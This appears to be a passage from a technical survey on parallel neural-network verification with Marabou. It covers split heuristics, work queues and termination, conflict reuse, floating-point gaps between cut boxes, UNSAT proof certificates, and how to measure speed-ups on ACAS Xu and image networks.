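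The polarity formula is the same as for ReLUs. A range of [−10, 10] has a polarity of 0 and splits into two similar halves. A range of [−10, 1] has a polarity of −0.82, and its positive half, where b lies in [0, 1], is probably much easier than the other. A sign split also makes the neuron's output constant in both halves, whereas the output still varies in the active half of a ReLU split. The solver picks the constraint with the polarity nearest zero among the first five candidates from the input side (k = 5 is a count here, not a percentage).

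Amir and colleagues tested the method on a binarized digit network with 784 inputs, using eight cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds per query. They used 500 queries to check whether a small change to an image could change the network's answer. Marabou solved 458 of them with polarity-based splitting and 218 with its default at the time, which halved input ranges. The comparison shows the advantage of splitting on phases in a network with many inputs, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage comes from polarity, because the test didn't include another way of choosing which phases to split on.

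Amir and colleagues also verified an XNOR-Net, a type of image network that combines binarized and ordinary layers. Earlier methods for binarized networks translated the whole network into a Boolean formula, which requires every part to be binary. Marabou solved 203 of 300 queries on a network that classifies pictures of clothing, with a two-hour limit per query. The average time was nine seconds for the 138 UNSAT answers and 1,318 seconds for the 65 SAT answers. They concluded that the search for counterexamples needed more work.

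### Learning the rule from earlier queries

No fixed rule is best on every network. Within Marabou, the main alternative to polarity is pseudo-impact, which *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) introduced. The solver minimizes a function that measures how badly the current assignment violates the ReLU constraints. During its search, it switches individual ReLUs from one phase to the other in that function and records how much the minimum changes. It then splits on the ReLU with the largest recent changes.

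On 990 queries about image networks, with one thread per query, pseudo-impact solved 730 and the 2020 polarity rule solved 711. Polarity solved 5 more than pseudo-impact on one digit network but 11 fewer on the taxiing networks. Running both rules side by side solved 742. Pseudo-impact has no records at the start of a search, so the solver uses a fixed rule for roughly the first three levels. A parallel run creates its initial parts at those levels, which favors a rule such as polarity that needs only the current bounds.

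The *Marabou Tutorial* describes the option --branch, which sets the rule Marabou uses to choose splits in its own search. Its values include polarity and babsr. Swisa and Katz instead use reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses each split, using experience from earlier queries about the network being verified. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation.

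The learned rule takes as input each ReLU's bounds, its phase if fixed, its polarity, its BaBSR score and the size of its current violation. It also takes the number of unfixed ReLUs, the current depth in the search tree and the number of splits so far. The rule then chooses both a ReLU and the phase to try first, so 300 unfixed ReLUs give 600 possible actions.

For each action, the network estimates the total future reward, and the solver takes the action with the highest estimate. Training starts from an expert's recorded decisions, called demonstrations. One part of the training objective favors copying these decisions, and the other corrects the estimates using the rewards that follow each action. The trained rule can begin by imitating good splits and later depart from them. A second copy of the network evaluates the chosen actions, because a network that evaluates its own choices tends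 to overestimate their value.

Swisa and Katz tested the rule on the ACAS Xu networks with two sets of queries. They used the first set to check standard safety properties and the second to check whether small changes to an input could change the advisory.

| Query set | Splitting rule | Solved | Average time (seconds) | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (170) | Learned | 147 | 693 | 839,000 |
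| Safety (170) | BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 779,000 |
| Safety (170) | Polarity | 143 | 771 | 795,000 |
| Safety (170) | Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 1,184,000 |
| Robustness (2,970) | Learned | 2,848 | 328 | 236,000 |
| Robustness (2,970) | Polarity | 2,826 | 349 | 223,000 |
| Robustness (2,970) | BaBSR | 2,794 | 377 | 266,000 |
| Robustness (2,970) | Pseudo-impact | 2,407 | 750 | 733,000 |

The learned rule solved the most queries in both sets, but its lead over polarity was small. On the safety queries, its average time was 79 seconds lower than polarity's. The average counts each timeout as one hour, so four fewer timeouts among 170 queries lower it by 85 seconds, which accounts for the whole difference. The learned rule needed more iterations than polarity on both sets, although the abstract reports a substantial reduction in iterations compared with modern rules. Pseudo-impact, which had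 narrowly beaten polarity on image networks, came last by a wide margin.

Swisa and Katz ran each query in a single Marabou solver on a machine with one CPU, so they did not test whether the rule makes good parts for parallel workers. A single solver has to solve both halves of an UNSAT query, so its running time depends on their sum. Parallel workers can solve the halves at the same time, so a learned rule for split-and-conquer would probably need a reward based on the slower half, like the one Zhai and Ge used for SAT.

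## Sending subqueries to workers and reusing what they learn

In split-and-conquer, free workers take subqueries from a shared queue. A worker that finds a solution stores it and sets a stop signal, which the other workers check at intervals while searching. The run ends once they have all detected the signal, so a worker in the middle of a long calculation can delay the end slightly.

Wu and colleagues add new parts to the back of the queue, so every initial part gets a first attempt before the solver returns to the hard ones. This helps when one of the initial parts contains a solution that is easy to find, but the queue can grow quickly. If there are 8 initial parts and each timeout splits a part into 4, five rounds in which every call timed out would leave 8 × 4^5 = 8,192 subqueries waiting. A single worker that always took the newest part would have only 8 + 5 × 3 = 23 waiting after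 five timeouts in a row, but it might spend hours in one hard region before trying the others.

### Knowing when every part is finished

The published pseudocode for split-and-conquer is a sequential loop that ends when the queue is empty. With several workers, checking only for an empty queue can give a wrong answer.

Suppose two workers solve the running example with the violation changed to y ≥ 3, and the first cut is at x1 = −0.5. In the half with x1 ≤ −0.5, y never exceeds 1.5, so the first worker soon returns UNSAT and finds the queue empty. If the program reports UNSAT at this point, it is wrong, because the second worker is still searching the other half, which contains the violation x1 = 1, x2 = 2. If that worker times out, it will add new parts to the queue after the program has given its answer.

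The program can avoid this error by keeping a counter of unfinished subqueries, both waiting and running. The counter starts at the number of initial parts. An UNSAT answer lowers it by one, and a timeout raises it by the number of new parts minus one. The program reports UNSAT only when the counter reaches zero. In the earlier trace with four workers, the counter starts at 4, falls to 1, and returns to 4 after the first timeout. It falls to 1 again, returns to 4 after the second timeout, and then falls to 0.

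The worker must make each change in one step. If it removes the subquery that timed out before adding the new parts, the counter can briefly drop from 1 to 0, and another worker may read it at that moment. Checking that the queue is empty and every worker is idle is equivalent to using a counter but has a similar weakness. If a worker takes the last entry before marking itself busy, the run briefly looks finished.

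Workers that find the queue empty should wait instead of exiting. In the same trace, three of the four workers run out of work within the first three seconds. If they exited, the fourth would solve all the later parts alone, and the run would take 33.5 seconds instead of 15.5. With static splitting, no new parts appear, so workers can safely exit when the queue is empty, but the program must still wait for running calls to finish.

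A crashed worker never reports an answer, so its subquery stays in the count of unfinished subqueries. The run then hangs, which is better than returning a false UNSAT. The program can recover by putting the subquery back in the queue.

The verifier Venus has the same termination problem for a different reason. It splits and solves at the same time. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) describes splitter processes, which divide the input box and put the parts in a jobs queue, and worker processes, which solve each part from that queue with the optimiser Gurobi and write the answers to a results queue. Venus stops at the first violation. If the workers are faster than the splitters, the jobs queue can be empty while more parts are on the way, so before stopping without a violation, Venus must also check that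 the splitters have finished.

The splitters in Venus decide when to stop from the share of ReLUs that are fixed, before any worker has tried the part. They give each part the score

(s − s0) / d^(1/m),

where s is the share of fixed ReLUs in the part, s0 the share in the original query, d the depth of the split, and m a setting. A splitter makes a cut only if the average score of the two halves is higher than the score of the part it would cut. A large m encourages deep splitting. At depth 16, the formula divides by 1.15 with m = 20, the value that Botoeva and colleagues used for ACAS Xu, and by 2 with m = 4, their value for images. Venus thus relies on a prediction of difficulty, as cube-and-conquer does.

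### Marabou's options

In Marabou 2.0, the Multi-thread Manager starts the workers. According to Wu and colleagues, each worker runs its own instance of Marabou's engine, including the preprocessor, bound propagation and case-by-case search. In split-and-conquer mode, the manager gives subqueries to idle workers, and a separate component, the QueryDivider, splits the queries. One version of the QueryDivider splits input ranges and another splits on ReLU phases, and developers can add others.

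The user controls the mode with six main options. The defaults below come from the documentation of Marabou's Python interface.

| Command line | Python | Python default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--snc` | `snc` | False | Turns on split-and-conquer |
| `--num-workers` | `numWorkers` | 1 | Number of workers |
| `--initial-divides` | `initialDivides` | 0 | Makes 2^value initial parts |
| `--initial-timeout` | `initialTimeout` | 5 | First timeout, in seconds |
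| `--num-online-divides` | `onlineDivides` | 2 | Makes 2^value parts after a timeout |
| `--timeout-factor` | `timeoutFactor` | 1.5 | Growth of the timeout |

These defaults match the 2019 experiments, so a user who changes only the number of workers leaves all but one of them idle until the whole query times out. The documentation also gives two defaults for the number of workers, 1 in the function's definition and 4 in the description below it. Isac calls this documentation outdated in the 2026 tutorial, so it is safer to set every value explicitly.

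The following command sets the parameters that the 2020 experiments used for ACAS Xu on eight cores, assuming that network size means the number of ReLUs:

```
build/Marabou network.onnx property.vnnlib --snc --num-workers=8 --initial-divides=3 --initial-timeout=30 --num-online-divides=2 --timeout-factor=1.5
```

If `--num-workers` is set without `--snc`, Marabou runs a portfolio instead of splitting the query, and the splitting options have no effect. The Python interface also has a `sncSplittingStrategy` option, which selects input splitting (`largest-interval`) or phase splitting (`polarity`). With the default, `auto`, Marabou chooses between them.

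### Running the parts as cloud functions

Marabou's threads all run on one machine, which limits the number of workers. To use more, Wu and colleagues built a second version, gg-Marabou, on the gg platform. A gg program is a graph of tasks, some of which depend on the results of others. Each task is an executable program that reads and writes files. It outputs either a result or further tasks, which gg adds to the graph and must run to obtain the result. The platform can run tasks as processes on one machine or send them to a cloud service such as AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on request and requires little setup.

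Each task in gg-Marabou works as follows:

1. The task reads a subquery and runs the solver on it until the timeout.
2. If the solver finishes, the task writes SAT or UNSAT as its result.
3. If the solver times out, the task splits the subquery and writes an extension of the graph, with a task for each part.

The answer to the original subquery then depends on the answers to its parts, and solving any part may extend the graph again. The graph serves the same purpose as the counter, because gg-Marabou can return UNSAT for the whole query only after every task that answer depends on has finished. Wu and colleagues tested scaling only on UNSAT queries, so their test does not measure how quickly gg-Marabou can stop its remaining tasks after a SAT answer. With equal numbers of workers, gg-Marabou took about as long as the threaded version.

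A worker on another machine needs the network, the original constraints, the constraints added by the splits, and the timeout. This is very little data for ACAS Xu, where each network has about 13,300 weights and constants, or roughly 53 kilobytes at four bytes each. An input split changes only the ranges of the five inputs, so ten numbers are enough to describe the part. A phase split needs a list of neurons and their phases. A worker that already has the network and the original constraints needs only the split constraints and the timeout to start a new part. It sends back only its answer and, if the answer is SAT, the violating input.

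Independent subqueries suit cloud functions, which typically run for a short time and then shut down, losing everything in memory. Solvers that exchange information must run at the same time, but a split-and-conquer task needs only its input files, so the platform can start it at any time, on any machine, and restart it if it fails.

However, the growing timeout can exceed the service's own time limit. On a service that ended every function after 15 minutes, a timeout that started at 5 seconds and grew by a factor of 1.5 with each cut would pass the limit at the 13th cut, when it reached 973 seconds. The user would then have to cap the timeout, and the guarantee that the run eventually ends would again depend on the cuts making the parts easier.

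### What each new subquery has to repeat

When a subquery times out, an ordinary verifier splits it and discards what the search found, so each new part starts with an empty search tree. The solver may then spend much of its time refuting combinations of phases it had already refuted before the timeout. Marabou's Python interface has an option called `restoreTreeStates`, off by default, which appears to let a new part resume from its parent's search tree, though the documentation describes it in only one line.

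Parallel workers also repeat each other's work. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier built on Marabou that records refuted combinations of phases as clauses, as a conflict-driven SAT solver does. In parallel mode, the verifier creates a new SAT solver for each subquery, and the workers do not share their clauses. It also writes a proof of each UNSAT answer, and the time it takes to check the proof gives some idea of how much reasoning the proof contains.

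On ACAS Xu queries that every tested version solved, Picid reached UNSAT answers 1.7 times as fast on 16 cores as on one, but the average time to check the proofs rose from 173 to 329 seconds. Isac and colleagues suggest that checking takes longer because the workers produce separate pieces of proof, and that sharing clauses could reduce the checking time. Repeated work is probably only part of the reason for the modest speed-up, since an unbalanced split would also leave some cores idle.

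### Passing conflicts from parent to child

In a paper from March 2026, Elsaleh and colleagues keep part of the search when a subquery times out and is split into smaller subqueries. They save the conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU phases that the solver has shown cannot occur in any solution, and pass them to the smaller subqueries.

The running example with y ≥ 3 has a simple conflict. If both ReLUs are active, y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, so no solution has both active. Suppose the solver finds this conflict and then times out, and the program cuts the box at x1 = −0.5. When the solver later makes the first ReLU active in either half, the conflict immediately forces the second to be inactive, so the solver doesn't have to search the case with both active again.

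The conflict remains valid because each half contains only inputs that were in the original box. If one half had a solution with both ReLUs active, the same input would be such a solution in the whole box, which the solver has already ruled out. Elsaleh and colleagues prove this for any two queries about the same network where the second query's input and output regions lie within the first's. The argument also works for parts created by a phase split, since each part keeps all its parent's constraints.

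A conflict from one half need not hold in the other. In the half with x1 ≤ −0.5, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 3 on y, so the solver has to split on a ReLU. Fixing the first ReLU to either phase lowers the bound to 1.5, so the solver records two conflicts, one ruling out each phase. Both depend on x1 ≤ −0.5. If the program copied them to the other half, they would rule out every input there, and the solver would miss the violation at x1 = 1, x2 = 2.

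This mistake would cause the same wrong result with any pair of boxes. When a solver refutes a box by splitting on phases, its conflicts together rule out every combination of phases. Copying all of them to another box would make that box look UNSAT even if it were SAT.

Splitting on ReLU phases lets workers share more than splitting on input ranges, because a worker can add the phase that defines its part to a conflict it finds. Suppose a worker is solving the part in which neuron 7 is active and finds that neurons 9 and 12 cannot both be active there. Then "neurons 7, 9 and 12 are not all active" holds for the original query, and every worker can use it. A conflict made only of phases cannot include an input condition such as x1 ≤ −0.5.

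Elsaleh and colleagues implemented the method in Marabou and used the SAT solver CaDiCaL to manage the conflicts. Each subquery has an identifier and a list of the ancestors whose conflicts it may use. Marabou first loads those conflicts into the SAT solver as clauses. After each round of bound propagation, it gives the SAT solver the phases fixed so far. If the SAT solver finds that these phases contradict the clauses, Marabou abandons that branch. If it finds that they force other phases, Marabou adds those phases as constraints.

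Sharing conflicts also requires every subquery to number the neurons the same way. Marabou's preprocessor merges equal variables and removes constant ones, which changes the numbering. If each subquery were preprocessed separately, "neuron 9" could refer to different neurons in different subqueries. Picid preprocesses the query once, before starting the workers, so that they all use the same Boolean variables.

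The conflicts in Elsaleh and colleagues' version can be longer than necessary because each one lists every phase the solver had chosen before reaching the contradiction. If only two of ten choices caused the contradiction, the full conflict still applies only when all ten recur. Picid traces back through the proof of each contradiction and keeps only the choices used in the proof. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shorter conflicts to future work because finding them takes additional analysis.

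### A test on spacecraft docking

The input-splitting test used queries about a spacecraft that a neural network steers towards a docking position. A second network serves as a certificate to show that the spacecraft arrives without entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a function of the spacecraft's state and must satisfy certain conditions throughout a region of states. A training program repeatedly adjusts the certificate, and a verifier looks for states that violate the conditions. The state has four dimensions, few enough for input splitting to work well.

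The training process generated 680 queries. Elsaleh and colleagues excluded the 189 that Marabou solved without any splits, because these could not benefit from inherited conflicts. For each of the other 491, the first attempt had a timeout of 5 seconds. After each timeout, the program halved the widest input range and multiplied the timeout by 1.5, with a limit of 1,200 seconds in total per query.

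| Method | Solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Each part starts afresh | 489 | 84.1 |
| Parts inherit conflicts | 491 | 43.9 |

The average time fell by 48%. Solving two more queries accounts for little of this, since saving the full 1,200 seconds on each would lower the average by only about 5 seconds. Leaving out the 189 easy queries, which took at most 5 seconds each, also makes little difference, since including them would lower the speed-up from 1.92 to about 1.88 at worst.

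The average query produced only 7.9 conflicts, which led the solver to abandon a branch or fix a phase 1.7 times. This is few for such a large saving, but one conflict can remove a large part of the search if it applies near the top of the tree, and a few hard queries may account for much of the average. Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou to add and remove constraints without re-encoding the network for each query. If the version without inheritance lacked this change, the change may account for some of the saving.

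Reusing conflicts also helped in a test without input splitting. For each of 1,000 images of digits, a program searched for the largest pixel change that could not alter the network's answer. Conflicts found for a larger allowed change remain valid for a smaller one. The program finished 185 images when it reused conflicts and 160 when it did not.

The published input-splitting procedure is sequential. It solves the left half, including any parts split from it, before starting the right half, and Elsaleh and colleagues do not report a number of workers. The test therefore measures a reduction in the solver's total work, and the gain in a parallel run could differ.

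The method should be easy to run in parallel, because a subquery inherits conflicts only from its ancestors, whose solver calls have all ended by the time it enters the queue. The program could store the conflicts with the subquery, and the two halves of a split could run at the same time without exchanging anything. This would also work for cloud functions, as long as the list of conflicts stayed short.

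However, a parallel run would have fewer conflicts to inherit at first. The test tried the whole query first, so even the first two halves had conflicts to use. A parallel run that starts with one part per worker creates those parts before any solver call, so there are no conflicts to inherit until some parts time out. Trying the whole query first would supply some conflicts, but the other workers would be idle during that attempt.

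## Checking that the combined answer is sound

To conclude that the whole query is UNSAT, a solver needs an UNSAT answer from every part, and the parts must together cover the whole query. Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the input that comes with it through the network. An UNSAT answer comes with no such input, so the user has to check the steps that led to it.

### How a combined UNSAT can be false

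Even if the solver answers every subquery correctly, the program that splits the query and combines the answers can lose a subquery, count a failed call as UNSAT, or leave a gap between neighboring boxes.

A part can disappear before any worker receives it, for example when a batch system rejects one job in a thousand. The splitting program can also leave parts out by design. Heule and Biere describe such a case in *Compositional Propositional Proofs*. march_cc, a lookahead solver for cube-and-conquer, listed the cubes that remained for a second solver but omitted the branches it had already refuted. The listed cubes therefore did not cover the whole search space, and a proof checker would have rejected the result. Heule and Biere changed march_cc to list those branches too, which added little work because the second solver could also refute them easily.

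Counting the answers can miss a lost part. If part 17 runs twice and part 18 never runs, 100 parts still produce 100 UNSAT answers. A safer method is to give every part an identifier and save the tree of splits before sending anything out. At the end, a separate script checks that every split in the tree has all its children and that every leaf has an UNSAT answer with the right identifier. Each answer should also include a checksum of the subquery the worker solved, to catch a worker that loaded the wrong network.

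A script that looks for SAT and reports UNSAT if it finds none turns crashes and timeouts into false UNSAT answers. For example, it ignores a worker that runs out of memory, because that worker prints no answer. Checking that every result is UNSAT can fail too. In Python, `all(r == "UNSAT" for r in results)` is true when the list is empty, so a run in which every worker crashed at the start would count as a proof. The script should mark every part as unresolved at first and change this only when the solver explicitly reports UNSAT and exits normally. To test the script, a user can kill a worker partway through a run or give a hard query an overall limit of one second. Neither run should end in UNSAT unless another worker has solved the missing part.

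The user can test the whole process by planting a violation. They pick an input inside one part, run the network on it, and change that part's output constraint so that the input violates it, leaving the other parts unchanged. The combined answer must then be SAT. Repeating the test for each part shows whether any part gets lost. The test can't detect inputs that no part covers, because every planted input lies inside a part.

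### Confirming a SAT answer

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that evaluating the network is enough to check a counterexample. The check should use the original network file and a program other than the verifier, and it has to confirm that the input lies in the original region and that the output violates the property. Marabou's preprocessor renumbers the variables, and Wu and colleagues explain that it must then translate any solution back to the old numbering. A check on the solver's internal variables would miss a mistake in that translation, which is why the original file matters.

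Rounding can affect the check when a solution lies on the edge of the region. In the running example with the violation y ≥ 3, only the corners (1, 2) and (1, −2) are solutions. A solver that works with rounded numbers might return x1 = 1.0000000001, which is just outside the box. Moving the input to the nearest point in the box gives x1 = 1 and y = 3, which is a violation. If the solver instead returns x1 = 0.9999999999 with x2 = 2, the output is 2.9999999999 and the check fails, even though the query is SAT.

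If a SAT answer fails the check, its subquery is still unresolved and should not be counted as UNSAT. The program should run the check before it tells the other workers to stop, because a false SAT would otherwise end the run with parts still unsolved.

### A gap caused by rounding

Suppose a program cuts the range [0, 1] into ten slices, numbered 0 to 9. It computes the lower end of slice j as 0.1·j and the upper end as the lower end plus 0.1. On paper, each slice ends exactly where the next begins. In double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, the middle slices come out as follows:

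| Slice | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6000000000000001 | 0.7000000000000001 |
| 7 | 0.7000000000000001 | 0.8 |

Slice 5 ends at 0.6 and slice 6 begins at 0.6000000000000001, so neither covers the real numbers in between. The other eight boundaries match. The mismatch arises because binary floating point cannot represent 0.1 exactly. The stored value is slightly too large, and 0.5 + 0.1 then rounds down while 0.1 × 6 rounds up. The stored value of 0.6 is slightly below the true one, so the exact number 0.6 is in the gap.

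This gap is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ wide and contains no double-precision number, so a network that takes double-precision inputs can never receive one from the gap. But an UNSAT answer covers all real inputs, so these ten slices do not justify it. Larger gaps can contain inputs the network can receive. If a program writes the slices to text files with six decimals, rounding lower bounds up and upper bounds down, a cut at 1/3 leaves a gap from 0.333333 to 0.333334, which contains about 18 billion double-precision numbers.

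The solution is to compute each cut point once and use the stored value for both neighbors:

```
cuts = [0.1 * j for j in range(10)] + [1.0]
slices = [(cuts[j], cuts[j + 1]) for j in range(10)]
```

Slice 5 now ends at 0.6000000000000001, exactly where slice 6 begins. The cut's small offset from 0.6 doesn't affect soundness. The program copies the last value from the original range, because a computed one might fall short of it. Repeated halving is also safe if the program computes each midpoint once and uses it for both halves.

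A script can test for gaps by comparing each interval's upper end with the next interval's lower end. The comparison must be exact, since a tolerance would hide small gaps. For boxes with several inputs, the script can check each split in the tree to confirm that the two halves differ only in the input that was cut and share the same cut point.

### A machine-checked proof of VERAPAK's splitting

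*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal proof about the part of the verifier VERAPAK that divides the input region. VERAPAK takes boxes from a queue. One component searches each box for violations, and another tries to prove it safe or unsafe. If the box remains undecided, the partitioning engine cuts it and returns the pieces to the queue. The engine chooses M of the box's N inputs, usually those with the widest ranges, and cuts each of those ranges into d equal slices.

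Davis and colleagues modeled this engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved three theorems:

- **Coverage:** the engine produces exactly d^M pieces, which together make up the original box and whose volumes add up to its volume.
- **Disjointness:** two pieces share at most a boundary.
- **Termination:** the process of cutting boxes ends, even if the other components never decide a box.

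The combined answer is sound as long as the pieces cover the original box. The main procedure in the Dafny code guarantees that the pieces lie inside the box, do not overlap, and have volumes that add up to the box's volume. It does not state coverage directly, but these properties imply it when the box has positive volume, because the pieces are closed boxes and any region they left uncovered would also have positive volume. A user can apply the same test to another partition by computing the volumes with exact fractions, leaving out any input whose range has zero width. The printed proof sketch for disjointness separates the pieces with a strict inequality, which fails when two slices share a boundary. The Dafny code correctly uses ≤.

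Termination needs an argument about the hardware, because a range of real numbers can be halved forever. The proof takes 2⁻¹⁴⁹, the smallest positive number in single precision (the 32-bit format), as the narrowest possible width. An input range of width W can then be cut at most

K = ⌈log_d(W / 2⁻¹⁴⁹)⌉

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a range of width 1 cut in half each time, K is 149. Each box in the model has a counter that starts at N × K and falls with every cut. With five inputs the limit is 745 cuts in a row, and a full binary tree of that depth has about 10²²⁴ leaves, so the theorem rules out an infinite run but not an impossibly long one.

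The counter is needed because limited precision alone does not end the splitting. In double precision, the range from 0.6 to 0.6000000000000001 has no number between its ends. Halving it with the engine's formula gives a single point and the same range again, so a program without a counter could repeat this cut forever. VERAPAK's main loop also stops at an overall time limit.

The proof assumes that arithmetic on real numbers is exact, that the two other components are sound, and that a library function correctly sorts the inputs by width. VERAPAK itself is written in Python, so Davis and colleagues tested the Python code by fuzzing (running it on many automatically generated inputs). They ran each function on 100,000 boxes, checked the results against the conditions from the Dafny proof, and found no violations.

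However, the tests could not have found a gap like the one at 0.6. Exact comparisons had raised false alarms because of rounding, so the tests allowed a relative error of 10⁻⁴ plus an absolute error of 10⁻⁵. At 0.6, this allows a difference of up to 0.00007, about 600 billion times the width of the gap. The engine computes the ends of its slices with the same formula as the ten-slice example, so in double precision it would leave the same gap when cutting [0, 1] into ten. If neighboring slices shared their cut points, the Python code would match the proof in this respect.

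### Certificates for UNSAT answers

The solver can also be wrong about a single part. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers in the annual competition have declared a property proved when a counterexample existed. Verifiers are large programs, and most use rounded arithmetic. With a proof certificate, a much simpler program can check an UNSAT answer without repeating the search.

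For linear constraints, certificates rely on Farkas' lemma. It states that a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the bounds. In the running example with y ≥ 4.5, suppose that both ReLUs are active. The equations are then:

- y − f1 − f2 = 0
- f1 − b1 = 0
- f2 − b2 = 0
- b1 − x1 − x2 = 0
- b2 − x1 + x2 = 0

Adding them gives y − 2·x1 = 0. But y is at least 4.5 and x1 is at most 1, so the left side is at least 2.5 and cannot be zero. The certificate for this case is five weights, all equal to 1. Checking the weights takes only multiplication and addition, even though finding them may take a long search. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing such certificates as exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the checker.

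A query that needs case splits has a tree of certificates, with a set of weights at each leaf. The running example has three leaves: the first ReLU inactive, the first active with the second inactive, and both active. The checker checks that the root matches the original query, that each split includes both phases of a ReLU, and that the weights at each leaf produce a contradiction. Some steps are not linear, such as concluding f2 ≤ 3 from b2 ≤ 3. The certificate includes these as lemmas, and the checker accepts each one only if it follows a rule from a fixed list.

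In the 2022 paper, Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou and tested them on the 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou answered UNSAT on 113 of these and produced a certificate for each. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in these certificates. Every leaf passed for 97 of the queries, one query had 55 rejected leaves, and the other 15 had one to three each. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved all 77 leaves UNSAT, in under 20 seconds each, so the answers were right although some of the weights were wrong. Producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average.

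These certificates do not cover Marabou's preprocessor, which runs before the certificate begins, so an error there would go unnoticed. Isac and colleagues also had to turn off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs. The checker may contain errors too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote and formally verified a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a system for proving programs correct. Their checker does not support some basic optimizations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

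### Joining the certificates of subqueries

The certificate of a subquery shows that one part has no solution. To cover the original query, a program can in principle place each of these certificates under the matching leaf of the split tree. For the running example, three workers would prove:

1. The first ReLU is not inactive.
2. The first ReLU is not active while the second is inactive.
3. The two ReLUs are not both active.

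The second ReLU must be in one phase or the other, so the last two statements together imply that the first ReLU is not active. This contradicts the first statement, so no solution exists. With input splitting, the joining step would use the fact that x2 ≤ 0 or x2 ≥ 0 for every real x2. That step fails if rounding leaves a gap between the two boxes' cut points, so checking a joined certificate would also reveal such gaps. It would reveal lost parts too, because the tree would have a leaf without a proof.

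The checker must also compare each certificate with the original query and the constraints on its branch. Otherwise, a worker that loaded the wrong network could supply a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The format that Duong and colleagues propose would make joining certificates especially simple. Each certificate lists only the phase choices that lead to each leaf, so a program could join two of them by adding each part's phase from the split to its entries and combining the lists. The checker confirms that the choices form a complete tree and then solves each leaf again with the optimiser Gurobi. The leaves are independent, so workers can check them in parallel. The format covers only phase splits, and the result depends on Gurobi being correct.

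Marabou itself did not offer joined certificates as of July 2026. In the tutorial from that month, Isac lists the option `--prove-unsat` as incompatible with split-and-conquer, Marabou's parallel mode, so users had to choose between that mode and a certificate for the whole query.

Picid, the verifier built on Marabou that learns from refuted phase combinations, removes this restriction. Each worker writes the proof of its subquery to a shared file. Once every worker has returned UNSAT, one of them adds the steps that derive UNSAT for the original query. The file uses Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, so existing checkers can read it. Isac and colleagues used Carcara, which uses exact arithmetic.

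| ACAS Xu queries | UNSAT answers | Valid proofs | Proofs with holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picid, one core | 98 | 97 | 1 |
| Picid, split-and-conquer on 16 cores | 109 | 96 | 1 |

A hole is a step that Picid leaves unproved because its own test of the weights failed. Split-and-conquer gave 11 more UNSAT answers but one fewer valid proof. That left 12 more UNSAT answers without a valid proof, probably because their proofs exceeded the checker's time or memory limit, since joined proofs took longer to check. Checking the workers' proofs separately might help. In Heule and Biere's test on a hard SAT problem, each core checked one solver's proof, and the waiting time fell by a factor of about three each time the number of cores doubled.

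Across all four sets of test queries, Carcara finished checking 520 proofs from the parallel mode. Of these, 516 (99.2%) were valid, two had holes and two were invalid. The valid share is slightly below the more than 99.9% that Isac and colleagues state.

The certificates are useful because they can show where an answer might be wrong. On a set of queries about control systems, Carcara rejected the proofs of two UNSAT answers that ordinary Marabou had not been able to give. On another query from the same set, Picid answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a solution. The holes in the proof of that false answer marked the parts of the search where Picid could have missed the solution. A user could give just those parts to a solver with exact arithmetic, as Isac and colleagues did in 2022 with the 77 rejected leaves.

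## Measuring the gain on ACAS Xu and image networks

The speed-up of a parallel run is the sequential solver's wall-clock time divided by the parallel solver's. The efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of workers. A run that finishes four times as fast with eight workers has an efficiency of 50%.

The speed-up alone doesn't show whether the splits made the query easier or the workers only shared the same amount of work. CPU time separates the two effects. If T1 is the sequential time, Tp the wall-clock time with p workers and W the CPU time of the parallel run, then

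T1 / Tp = (T1 / W) × (W / Tp).

The first factor measures how much work the splits saved or added. The second measures how busy the workers were and cannot exceed p. In the earlier trace with four workers, W was 39.5 s and Tp was 15.5 s, so the second factor is 2.5. If the unsplit query took 60 s on one core, the first factor would be 1.5 and the speed-up 3.9. If it took 30 s, the speed-up would be 1.9, and the parallel run would use about a third more CPU time than the sequential solver.

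SAT and UNSAT queries need separate figures, because a few lucky SAT queries can produce a very large average speed-up.

Both runs also need the same settings. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) compared a verifier on one graphics processor (GPU) with a version that used two. Early runs showed a spurious 27-fold advantage for the two-GPU version. The workloads differed because the single-GPU version enlarged its batches automatically and pruned subproblems during each round, while the two-GPU version had these features turned off. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that makes both versions process the same number of subproblems per round.

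### Why total times can mislead

Papers often report the number of queries each solver finished and the total time it spent on them. Dividing two such totals gives a speed-up only if both solvers finished the same queries, because the totals leave out the time spent on unsolved ones.

In the 2020 experiments by Wu and colleagues, which limited each query to one hour, the ratio of total solving times can overstate or understate the gain from input splitting. On digit-recognition networks, sequential Marabou proved 140 queries UNSAT in 64,418 s, and Marabou with input splitting proved 78 in 27,134 s. The ratio makes input splitting look 2.4 times as fast, although it proved little more than half as many queries. On ACAS Xu property 1, the sequential solver proved 17 queries in 32,455 s and input splitting proved 42 in 37,125 s, so the ratio makes input splitting look slower, although it proved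 more than twice as many.

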